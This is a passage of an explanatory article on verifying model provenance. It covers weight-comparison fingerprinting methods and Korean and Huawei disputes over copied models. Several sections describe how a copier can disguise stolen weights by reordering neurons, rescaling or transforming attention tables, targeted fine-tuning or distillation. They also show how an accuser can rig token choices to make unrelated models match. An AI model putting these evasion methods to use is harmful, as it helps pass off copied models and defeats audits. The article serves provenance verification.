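The same arithmetic can also estimate the minimum GPU time needed to train a model. At 40% of the rated 16-bit speed, which would be good for a large run, training Solar Open 2 would take about 330,000 GPU-hours. A company with 200 chips would need more than two months, even if nothing went wrong. If it released such a model two weeks after buying the chips, it would need to explain how the model was trained.

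This check works best for large models. If Northfield claimed to have trained an 8-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, the training would have taken about 150,000 GPU-hours at the same efficiency. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $450,000, which many small companies could afford. Northfield could also have rented the chips, so the absence of visible equipment is weak evidence against the claim. The hospital could ask for the cloud provider's invoices and the names of the engineers who ran the training. A company may be able to fine-tune a model but not train one from scratch, just as the factory could finish pencils but not make enough of them.

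The check can expose an impossible claim, but a supplier that knows the formula can invent feasible figures that pass it.

### Where goods and models differ

Customs investigators rely on goods existing in limited quantities. If a Vietnamese province exports more switches to the United States than it makes or imports, the extra ones must have come from another source. Models aren't limited in this way. Northfield can download Tern-8B once and sell access to thousands of hospitals, while Tern Labs keeps its own copy. The numbers of downloads and customers don't need to match, so the formula that Iyoha and colleagues used has no counterpart for models.

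Downloads also cross borders without a customs declaration. A hub may keep private logs, but a copy can then pass between companies on a hard drive or through a private server, and nobody has to record it. Investigators can't compare two governments' records of the transfer because neither government has any.

Timing is also less revealing for models than for goods. According to the White House, Exiger, a company that analyzes supply chains, treats goods that leave a third country within 90 days of arriving as likely to have passed straight through. A developer can substantially retrain a model within 90 days, or keep an untouched copy for a year before renaming it.

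Unlike a buyer, customs also has the power to visit factories and to impose penalties as high as the goods' value in the United States. The hospital can inspect only what its contract allows.

In one respect, though, models are easier to investigate than cotton. A laboratory needs physical samples from many regions to interpret an isotope test, but anyone can download an open-weight model. Once a parameter count or a leftover license file suggests a parent model, an investigator can compare the two sets of weights directly.

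## Comparing the weights of two models

Suppose Northfield lets an investigator examine the files of "Northfield-8B", and the model has as many weights as Tern-8B. The investigator can download Tern-8B and compare the two models weight by weight. If Northfield only renamed Tern-8B, every weight will match. If Northfield trained it further, most weights will differ slightly, and the investigator has to judge whether they are still too similar to be a coincidence.

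### Why descent leaves traces

Training from scratch starts from random weights. A huge number of weight settings work about equally well in a large model, and the random start largely determines which one a run reaches. Two runs with the same design and data but different random starts therefore end with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, so it usually changes them only a little.

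How far a model's weights move from the original depends on the amount of further training. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compared the query weights of Meta's Llama-2-7B with those of two descendants, a chat version and CodeLlama. CodeLlama had received about 500 billion tokens of further training. Query weights are one of four tables (query, key, value and output) in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token matters to the current one. In each of the first eight layers, CodeLlama's query weights had moved 13 to 20 times as far from the original as the chat version's.

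The simplest comparison uses cosine similarity, which for two lists of weights u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (length of u × length of v)

If u and v point in random directions, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Their similarity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d, so a typical value is about 1/√d. That is 1/64, or about 0.016, for lists of 4,096 numbers, and about 0.0002 for a whole table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. A similarity of 0.9 between two such tables could not plausibly arise by chance.

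Trained weights aren't quite random directions, however. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports raw similarities of 0.089 between Llama-2-7B and the independently trained OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 between Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. These values are far below those for ordinary fine-tunes but far above the formula's prediction. An investigator should therefore compare a score with the scores of real pairs of independently trained models.

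### Rearranging a model without changing its answers

Someone who wants to hide a copy can remove this similarity without any training. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block of thousands of neurons. A table W₁ computes one number for each neuron from the input x, a function f transforms each number separately, and a table W₂ combines the results. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the output.

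Take a block with two neurons that computes

5 f(3x₁ + x₂) + 7 f(−2x₁ + 4x₂)

Its incoming weights, read in order, are (3, 1, −2, 4). Swapping the two neurons gives the same sum, but the list becomes (−2, 4, 3, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is −0.13. In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the neurons,

W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x)

This holds because f acts on every neuron in the same way, so reordering the neurons before or after f gives the same result. Pᵀ then puts them back in their original order. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the number of possible orders has about 40,000 digits.

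Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public models. The similarity between Llama-2-7B and its chat version fell by 0.993, to almost nothing, and the other three pairs also lost more than 93% of their signal. An investigator can search for the order that best lines the neurons up again, but on a small test model this search took 76 times as long as Thakur and Khoury's method, which doesn't need it.

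Other changes work in a similar way. With some choices of f, a copier can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. In attention, the model uses the query and key tables only together, so a copier can multiply one by a matrix C and the other by a matching inverse:

W_Q → W_Q C and W_K → W_K (C⁻¹)ᵀ

Many models, including Llama, also encode each token's position between these two steps, which limits what C can be. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on OPT-1.3B, an older model without that restriction. The weights changed greatly, but the model's raw output scores changed by less than 0.001.

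### Products that cancel the changes

The query and key changes cancel when the tables are multiplied together, because W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. HuRef, a method that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, built fingerprints from products of this kind. It also had to deal with a copier who reorders the model's whole internal coordinate system, so it multiplied the product on both sides by E, the lists of numbers that represent a chosen set of tokens. If the copier applies a reordering P everywhere,

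(EPᵀ)(PW_Q C)(C⁻¹W_KᵀPᵀ)(PEᵀ) = E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ

and the fingerprint stays the same.

But whoever runs the test has to choose the tokens in E, which lets a dishonest accuser cheat. A supplier accused on the basis of a HuRef score therefore has reason to ask who chose them. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used a search that repeatedly mutated the tokens and kept the choices that made two unrelated models look most alike. After 100 rounds, the similarity between Llama-2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B had risen from 28% to 95% without any change to either model.

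### Spectral fingerprints

SELF avoids having to choose tokens by using singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches space along each of its main directions. Reordering the coordinates changes the directions but not the amount of stretching. For each of the first eight layers, SELF takes the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. It rescales each list and adds up the absolute differences between the two models' lists. If the total is below 24, SELF classifies the models as related.

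The distance from Llama-2-7B was 0.02 for a 4-bit quantized copy and 0.8 for the chat version, while the nearest of ten unrelated models, Mistral-7B, was at 34.5. On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF was right 99.6% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 partly for its accuracy on LeafBench, which was the highest of any they tried, though any threshold from 22 to 26 kept accuracy above 99%.

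*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with GhostSpec, which uses the singular values of the query–key and value–output products. GhostSpec also looks for the best way to line up the two models' layers, so it can compare a model with a version that has lost or gained layers. On 55 pairs of models, its better variant reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The score on new pairs would probably be lower, because Wang and colleagues set each method's threshold at the value that worked best on those same 55 pairs.

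Singular values are imperfect fingerprints because two matrices can stretch space by similar amounts in completely different directions. GhostSpec gave Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, whose origin was in dispute, a similarity of 0.93 to Qwen2.5-14B. Wang and colleagues called this a potential connection that needed further evidence. They were right to be cautious, because the same chart shows a similarity of 0.78 between Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which Meta and Alibaba released as separate models.

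He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compressed the fingerprint much further, to eight numbers per model. They used the gate weights, a table in the feed-forward block that controls how much of each neuron's signal passes through. For each layer, they calculated one number for how evenly its singular values are spread, then averaged these into the eight numbers. The similarity between two models is the squared correlation between their eight numbers.

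This fingerprint separated related from unrelated models perfectly on 29 pairs, but it made errors on a larger set of 120. With a threshold of 0.9, it found 27 of the 30 related pairs in the larger set and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that spectral similarity also reflects a shared recipe. Its score is based on how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. Across more than 110 pairs, models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored between independent models and models with a common base. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models averaged 0.479. Under Cisco's definition of descent, models of different sizes in a series are independent unless one inherits weights from another, so an intermediate spectral score may indicate a shared developer rather than copied weights.

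For models known to share a base, Chen and colleagues also compared the directions of the singular vectors, which shift as training continues. Llama-3.1-8B's alignment with the original was 0.976 after they fine-tuned it on 10% of a public dataset and 0.889 after they fine-tuned it on the full dataset. Older measures stayed above 0.99 throughout. A buyer could use this alignment score to check a seller's claim to have retrained a base model extensively, although the type of training also affects the score.

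### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury's method, from August 2026, keeps the directions as well. For each layer it multiplies the feed-forward block's outgoing and incoming tables, M = W_out W_in. Reordering or rescaling the neurons cancels out in the product:

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

Training gives this product a feature that independent models share. A layer in these networks adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and M develops a strong component along the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Left in place, this would make unrelated models look slightly alike. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

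R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and d is the width of the model. They pair up the layers of the two models that match best, calculate the cosine similarity between the R matrices in each pair, and average the results. In tests on small models, the subtraction cut the similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

They then compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models. The chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna-7B (a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama) scored 0.996, and CodeLlama scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored between −0.00005 and 0.0004. R has 16.8 million entries for models of this size, so chance alone would give values of around 0.0002 per layer.

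The method works only on two models of the same depth and width. It also needs several independent models of that design as a baseline, and these are scarce for most architectures. Thakur and Khoury call a pair related if it scores higher than every independent model. With n independent models, the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/(n + 1). For Llama 2, which has seven independent models, that is 0.125, even though the gap between scores of 0.0004 and 0.336 looks decisive.

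### Testing whether two models started independently

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to get a much stronger p-value from a single pair. They test the hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights. Instead of removing the effect of neuron order, they use it as evidence. Fine-tuning leaves neurons in place, so neuron 500 of a base model is still neuron 500 of its fine-tune. Two independent models have no reason to agree on the order. The argument goes as follows:

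1. Before training, every neuron in a layer gets its starting weights from the same random distribution, so every order of the neurons is equally likely.
2. Standard training methods treat all neurons alike. Shuffling the neurons and then training gives the same model as training and then shuffling.
3. Every order of the finished model A was therefore equally likely too. If model B is independent of A, A's actual order should match B no better than a random order would.
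4. The investigator measures the similarity between A and B, makes T randomly shuffled copies of A, and measures the similarity of each copy to B.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, A's real order is equally likely to take any of the T + 1 places in the ranking (Zhu and colleagues break ties at random), so it comes first with probability 1/(T + 1), or 1% with 99 shuffles. Shuffling substitutes for training the model again with different random choices, so the investigator never has to retrain anything.

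But a p-value of 0.01 is too weak for searching a large collection. If the investigator checked an independent model against 150 possible parents, one or two would reach that p-value by chance. This version of the test needs more shuffles to produce lower p-values, so Zhu and colleagues devised a faster one. It pairs each neuron in A with the most similar available neuron in B and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. For independent models, the pairing is a random order, and a standard formula gives the probability of any given degree of agreement. The results from different layers are independent, so Fisher's method can combine them. For L layers, −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

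Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. With the faster tests, the p-values for Llama 2's descendants were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. These descendants included Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama-2-70B.

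Investigators should test a model's weights rather than rely on its name, as two versions of Vicuna show. Version 1.5's weights overwhelmingly matched Llama 2's, but version 1.1's did not (p = 0.16) because it comes from the original Llama, which Meta trained separately. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, yet its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than some independent models' predictions did.

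The guarantee against false alarms requires only model A to meet the symmetry assumptions, so Tern Labs could run the test on its own model without trusting Northfield. But if Northfield had shuffled the neurons after copying, the test would probably miss the copy, so a high p-value doesn't rule out copying by a supplier who might have done this.

Zhu and colleagues built a second test for that situation, using the gated feed-forward blocks of modern models, where each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. A copier who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way or the model breaks. The test runs text through both models, matches their neurons using each set in turn, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its values for the 141 independent pairs were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be, and it detected every related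 pair. It still worked after Zhu and colleagues replaced single feed-forward blocks with new ones trained to imitate them.

This test can also find parts reused from another model. Meta has said that it made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably kept. With the faster order-based test, Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B probably shares its token table and some attention weights with Mistral-7B, although the two models' designs partly differ.

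A match of this kind doesn't show who copied whom. Northfield-8B and Tern-8B would also match if both had started from a third company's model, so the investigator needs dates or other records to establish the direction of copying.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

Some methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads text. They still need access to the model's internals, but they work despite larger changes to its structure. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) feed both models 60 pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and record how attention shifts. Six fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B, including CodeLlama and Llemma, all scored above 0.98, while unrelated families scored below 0.22.

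Activations can be misleading, however, because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with no common ancestry. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, even after correction for a bias in the usual similarity measure. REEF, an earlier activation method, takes only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, so it would not have identified any of these pairs as unrelated. Tang and colleagues also found that one Qwen3 model was closer to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model than to its own instruction-tuned version.

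### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco has combined several weight comparisons in a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, which runs on an ordinary processor. It either compares two models or searches a database for the closest relatives of one. It works in two stages, and the second combines five signals into a score between 0 and 1:

- **Embedding anchor similarity.** The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. This signal compares how the embeddings relate to one another, a pattern that fine-tuning largely preserves.
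- **Embedding norm distribution.** This compares the lengths of the embeddings, which reflect how often the tokens appeared in training. Two independent models trained on similar text might also resemble each other here.
- **Norm layer fingerprint.** Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a model at a manageable size. They have few weights, which change little in fine-tuning. Similarity in these layers is also open to dispute, as a South Korean developer's experience showed.
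- **Layer energy profile.** This compares how the overall size of the weights rises and falls through the layers, much like Chen and colleagues' score.
- **Weight-value cosine.** This is the direct cosine similarity between samples of corresponding layers. It should be near zero for independent models, but shuffling the neurons would destroy it wherever the samples come from feed-forward blocks.

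If the tool can't calculate a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and gives the others more weight. It also compares tokenizers but doesn't count them in the score, because unrelated models often share one.

Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as related. The tool misclassified four pairs. According to Cisco, these involved either distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers and half the width, or completely rebuilding the vocabulary for continued training in a specialized field. Both descriptions fit related pairs. If all four were related, the tool found 51 of the 55 related pairs (93%) and raised no false alarms. With only 56 unrelated pairs tested, however, the true false positive rate could still be about 5%.

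Some of the errors occur because Cisco counts distilled models as descendants even when distillation leaves no trace in the weights. Thakur and Khoury's small distilled models scored 0.002, the same as unrelated models, and both they and Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent. Model names add to the confusion. SELF identified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B because DeepSeek started from that model's weights, but it could not have detected the DeepSeek model that generated the training examples.

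The tool's first stage is harder to defend. It compares the two models' configuration files before loading any weights, and Cisco says that models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related". Thakur and Khoury's seven independent models share Llama-2-7B's depth, width and feed-forward size, so a rule based on those features would call all seven related. The rule would also misclassify 141 of the 210 pairs in Zhu and colleagues' set, where all 21 models share an architecture. Cisco's own definition of descent excludes models that share only an architecture.

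Yet Cisco reports that the tool correctly distinguished OpenLLaMA from Llama 2. The first stage must therefore either require more than matching basic dimensions or pass pairs with matching dimensions on to the second stage. The two models' configuration files differ in details such as the maximum text length, which may be enough for the first stage to tell them apart. A closer imitation might match those details too, so a buyer should accept a "related" result from the tool only if it is based on the weights.

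### How the methods compare

All of these methods require both models' weights. The error rates come from different test sets, so they don't support a ranking.

| Method | Also needed | Changes it survived | Test set | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef's products, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | Chosen tokens | Reordering, light fine-tuning | 65 models | Missed 11% of related models at a 1% false positive rate |
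| SELF | Nothing | Reordering, fine-tuning, quantization, pruning | 65 models | Missed 2% at a 1% false positive rate |
| GhostSpec, by Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Reordering, fine-tuning, pruning, merging, added layers | 55 pairs | F1 of 0.987, with the threshold tuned on the same pairs |
| Gate spectra, by He and colleagues | Nothing | Fine-tuning, quantization, pruning | 120 pairs | Missed 10%; 4.4% false positives |
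| Residual signatures, by Thakur and Khoury | Independent models of the same shape | Reordering, rescaling, fine-tuning, quantization, pruning | 10 public models, plus small test models | None on the public models |
| Order-based test, by Zhu and colleagues | Same architecture | Up to 750 billion tokens of further training, but not reordering | 210 pairs | Missed none; the user sets the false positive rate |
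| Neuron-matching test, by Zhu and colleagues | Input text | Reordering, pruning, replaced feed-forward blocks | 210 pairs | Missed none; no guaranteed false positive rate |
| Model Provenance Kit, by Cisco | Nothing | Fine-tuning, quantization, merged adapters | 111 pairs | 4 errors, apparently all misses |

For two models of the same shape, the order-based test is the best place to start because a low p-value has a clear meaning. If the p-value is not low, the investigator should run the residual signature or the neuron-matching test in case somebody has shuffled the neurons. Spectral fingerprints are most useful for searching many models quickly or comparing models of different shapes, but any match needs confirmation.

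### Where the comparisons fail

**Heavy continued training** weakens most of these signals. In SELF's comparison, HuRef's product score was above 0.99 for light fine-tunes of Llama 2 but only 0.26 for CodeLlama and 0.23 for Llemma. *ATTNDIFF* reports 0.51 for both, so the figures depend on the implementation, but the drop is large in both papers. SELF's own distance for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 21.0, not far below its cutoff of 24. Composer 2 received continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and nobody has published a comparison of its weights with Kimi's, so it is unclear how strongly they would match.

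**Pruning to a much smaller shape** also makes a model hard to match to its parent. Sheared-Llama-1.3B keeps less than a fifth of Llama-2-7B's weights. Straight after pruning, its distance from its parent was 23.3 by SELF's measure, which barely counts as related. HuRef's direct comparison gave 0, and residual signatures can't compare models of different widths. GhostSpec did better, with a similarity of 0.89 for the finished 1.3B model.

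**Merges** can contain too little of a parent to detect. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues ran on LeafBench missed dot-v2.7, a merge that includes a small share of TinyLlama. Cisco's definition has no minimum share, so a model can count as a descendant even if no current test would find the link. A merge may also match models other than its parents. SELF placed the Japanese model EvoLLM-JP-7B at nearly the same distance, 2.1 to 2.2, from each of its three parents. All three descend from Mistral-7B, so any other fine-tune of Mistral might have matched about as well.

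**Rebuilding a model's vocabulary** replaces its token embeddings, which two of Cisco's five signals depend on. The attention and feed-forward weights may still show traces of the parent model, so the investigator should compare those weights separately when the tokenizers differ.

**A missing reference model** makes every method fail, because the investigator has nothing to compare the model with. Cisco's database started with about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. If Northfield had started from a private model it bought from another company, a search would find no match, just as it would for a model trained from scratch. A report of "no match found" should therefore always list the models checked.

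A test with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 30,000 false matches if applied to all 3 million models on Hugging Face. The same rate is much less of a problem when the hospital is checking one parent model that it already suspects because of a parameter count or license file.

**Deliberate evasion** is the least-tested case. Cisco's list of difficult benchmark cases includes no models altered to fool the tool. In studies that tried evasion, the damage to the model's performance varied widely. When Zhang, Xu and Zheng fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to change its SELF fingerprint, the distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become much worse at predicting text. The gate fingerprint developed by He and colleagues was easier to disturb. A targeted change to the weights lowered the similarity between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version from 1.0 to 0.89, while perplexity, a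 measure of prediction error, rose by only 3%. Thakur and Khoury lowered their own score to the level of an unrelated model while raising the loss, also a measure of error, by 1.5%, though only on a small network. Hiding the match more reliably raised the loss by 12%.

A copier with a larger budget could evade all of these tests by distilling the original into a model trained from random weights. Northfield may also refuse to give the hospital the files. In that case the investigator can only send the product questions and study the answers, as researchers have done with NVIDIA's Nemotron models.

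## South Korea's test of models that had to be trained from scratch

In January 2026 the South Korean government had to decide whether five teams it was funding had trained their AI models from scratch. Critics had accused two of them, Upstage and Naver Cloud, of using Chinese weights. Upstage's accuser had relied on a misleading comparison and apologized within days. Naver Cloud did use Chinese weights, though only for part of its model, and the government disqualified the team.

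### What the ministry required

The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the Independent AI Foundation Model project as a tournament, eliminating the weakest team roughly every six months and moving that team's resources to the others. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that 15 groups of companies applied and that in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The project has a budget of about $350 million for chips, data and researchers.

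Digital Today reports that the ministry's guidance defined an independent model as a domestic one whose makers did everything from design to pretraining, rather than a fine-tuned foreign model. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* adds that teams could use open-source tools but had to develop their own architecture, data and training process. They also had to keep the model free of outside licensing constraints, be transparent and comply with open-source licenses.

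The ministry scored the models out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for user testing. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 experienced AI users tried services built on the models. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. Independence was a separate condition, so a high score could not make up for failing it.

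### The accusation against Upstage

On January 1, two weeks before the results, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some LayerNorm weights in the two models.

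Each LayerNorm (normalization layer) in these two models has 4,096 weights, which start at 1 and usually stay positive. Two lists of positive weights have a high cosine similarity even if the models are unrelated, because there are no negative products to cancel the positive ones.

The lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 0.8) both average 1, but their deviations from that average are uncorrelated. Multiplying the lists term by term and adding the results gives 4.00, and the squares in each list add up to 4.10, so their cosine similarity is 4.00/4.10, or about 0.98.

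The same happens with long lists. Suppose the LayerNorm weights of two unrelated models both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The average product of two corresponding weights is 1 × 1 = 1, because the lists vary independently. The average square within each list is 1 + 0.18². The expected similarity is therefore

cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.18²) = 1 / 1.0324 ≈ 0.97

This is about what Ko reported, and it requires no copying at all.

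Subtracting each list's mean before comparing them removes the problem. The short lists become (0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2), and their similarity is exactly 0. The cosine similarity of two lists after this subtraction is called the Pearson correlation. For unrelated lists of 4,096 weights, it should typically be within a few hundredths of zero.

### What the controls showed

Ko's company later redid the comparison properly. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* added two controls: INTELLECT-3, which is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. These are the averages for the normalization layer before each attention block:

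| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Microsoft's model looked more like Solar Open than GLM did, so one extra comparison would have shown that the accusation didn't hold up.

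Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, layer 10 of one model should have matched layer 10 of the other much better than layer 30. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for the rest. Sionic also checked whether INTELLECT-3's developer had frozen the normalization layers during fine-tuning, since that would have made the model's perfect score nearly meaningless. Fine-tuning had changed up to 96% of the values in the earliest layers, though the changes were small.

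Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can't show whether one model derives from another, and recommended methods such as HuRef that use more of the model. The low correlation makes an ordinary fine-tune of GLM very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that someone copied GLM and reordered its internal coordinates, because that would also scramble these weights.

A hospital that has Northfield-8B compared with Tern-8B should ask for the same two controls, a known fine-tune of Tern-8B and an independent model.

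### Upstage opens its records

Without waiting for a better analysis, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and checkpoints on January 2 to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched online, according to Digital Today. Ko apologized the next day and said he had gone public before doing further checks because the model was a matter of national interest.

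Kim was right that independent models naturally have similar LayerNorm weights by this measure. He argued less convincingly that the disputed weights were only 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The first figure is about right, since two normalization layers in each of 48 layers come to some 393,000 weights out of 102.6 billion. But Ko had compared only those weights, so the comparison was no evidence about the rest.

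Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open's vocabulary has about 196,000 entries, GLM's has about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. Kim put the overlap at 41% and said that tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. Measured against GLM's smaller vocabulary, the overlap is 53%, still below 70%.

The architectures do resemble each other, partly by design. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that Upstage kept its arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because those designs had already worked. The report also gives enough information to check whether the training was feasible. Upstage had 480 B200 chips and planned to train a model with 12 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens in three months. By the usual rule of thumb, each chip would have needed to perform about 390 trillion operations per second, a plausible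 17% of its rated 16-bit speed.

Showing checkpoints to an audience is a weaker test than proof-of-learning, in which a verifier repeats part of the training. But Upstage's records covered the whole run, including the beginning, where a copied model would have been hardest to explain. Few companies could produce such records within a day unless they had kept them during training. A buyer who expects to need them should ask for them before training starts.

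### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A similar accusation six months earlier had ended without a clear answer. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means reusing an ordinary model's weights to make a mixture-of-experts model.

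Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out the group's evidence. They took the four attention tables in every layer and reduced each table to a single number, the standard deviation of its weights. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changed from the first layer to the last. They then calculated the correlation between Pangu's curves and Qwen's:

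| Attention table | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Yoon and colleagues, unlike Ko, used controls from the start. The curves of NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct were nearly identical to those of its Llama parent. The curves of Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba openly upcycled from a smaller model, were also close to its parent's. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

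Huawei denied the claim. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training anyone else's model, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The accusers had also found a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Pangu's code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and labeled it as the licenses required. That explanation is reasonable, since a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the model's weights.

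Zhang (2025) reports in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* that critics considered standard deviations too crude to establish similarity. A standard deviation measures how widely the weights in a table vary but not where each one is, so two entirely different tables can have the same standard deviation. Each curve also has only one point per layer, and similar training methods can make two curves rise and fall together. In Yoon and colleagues' own results, some pairs within the Qwen family scored about 0.9, not far below Pangu's score.

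Later work strengthened this criticism. Chen and colleagues tested what appears to be the same parameter-distribution fingerprint on independently trained models, and its scores clustered near the top of the scale. HuRef and a newer weight-based method, *AWM*, gave scores near zero on the same models. The Pangu score of 0.927 is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

HonestAGI's project page, which sweetsky123 reposted as *LLM Fingerprint* after the original disappeared, also reports that the two models matched in their attention biases, extra weights that Qwen2.5 kept after most developers had stopped using them. HonestAGI concedes that unrelated models can overlap in one or two kinds of weights, but argues that Pangu overlapped with Qwen2.5 in too many to be unrelated. These comparisons also relied on standard deviations, so they share the method's weaknesses and aren't fully independent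 evidence. HonestAGI also mentions messages from people who claimed to be whistleblowers on Huawei's team, but says it couldn't verify them.

A buyer should treat Pangu's origin as disputed. The spectral comparison by Wang and colleagues also put Pangu close to Qwen2.5-14B, but they called for further evidence. Comparing the individual weights would be more convincing, and *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes a way to do this that works on upcycled models and on models with different tokenizers. Huawei could also answer the question as Upstage did, by showing checkpoints from early in training.

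### Naver's borrowed encoder

Naver Cloud admitted using a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* reports that Naver called the encoder an "optic nerve" that only converts signals, said it had chosen a proven encoder for compatibility and efficiency, and offered to replace Qwen's with its own.

Press reports disagree with Naver's own reports about which models were involved. Digital Today and Asia Business Daily name the source as "Qwen 2.4", but NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) names Qwen2.5-VL as the source of the encoder's architecture. Asia Business Daily also describes the 32B model as able to process audio, but Naver's report covers only text, images and video. The model that processes audio is a smaller one, described in NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026). The ministry objected to both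 video and audio encoders, so it seems to have considered the smaller model too.

The 8B model shows how many origins a single product can have:

| Part | Where it came from | What Naver did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Naver | Pretrained it |
| Vision encoder | Qwen2.5-VL's design | Trained it further |
| Audio encoder | An existing encoder that started from OpenAI's Whisper | Left it unchanged |
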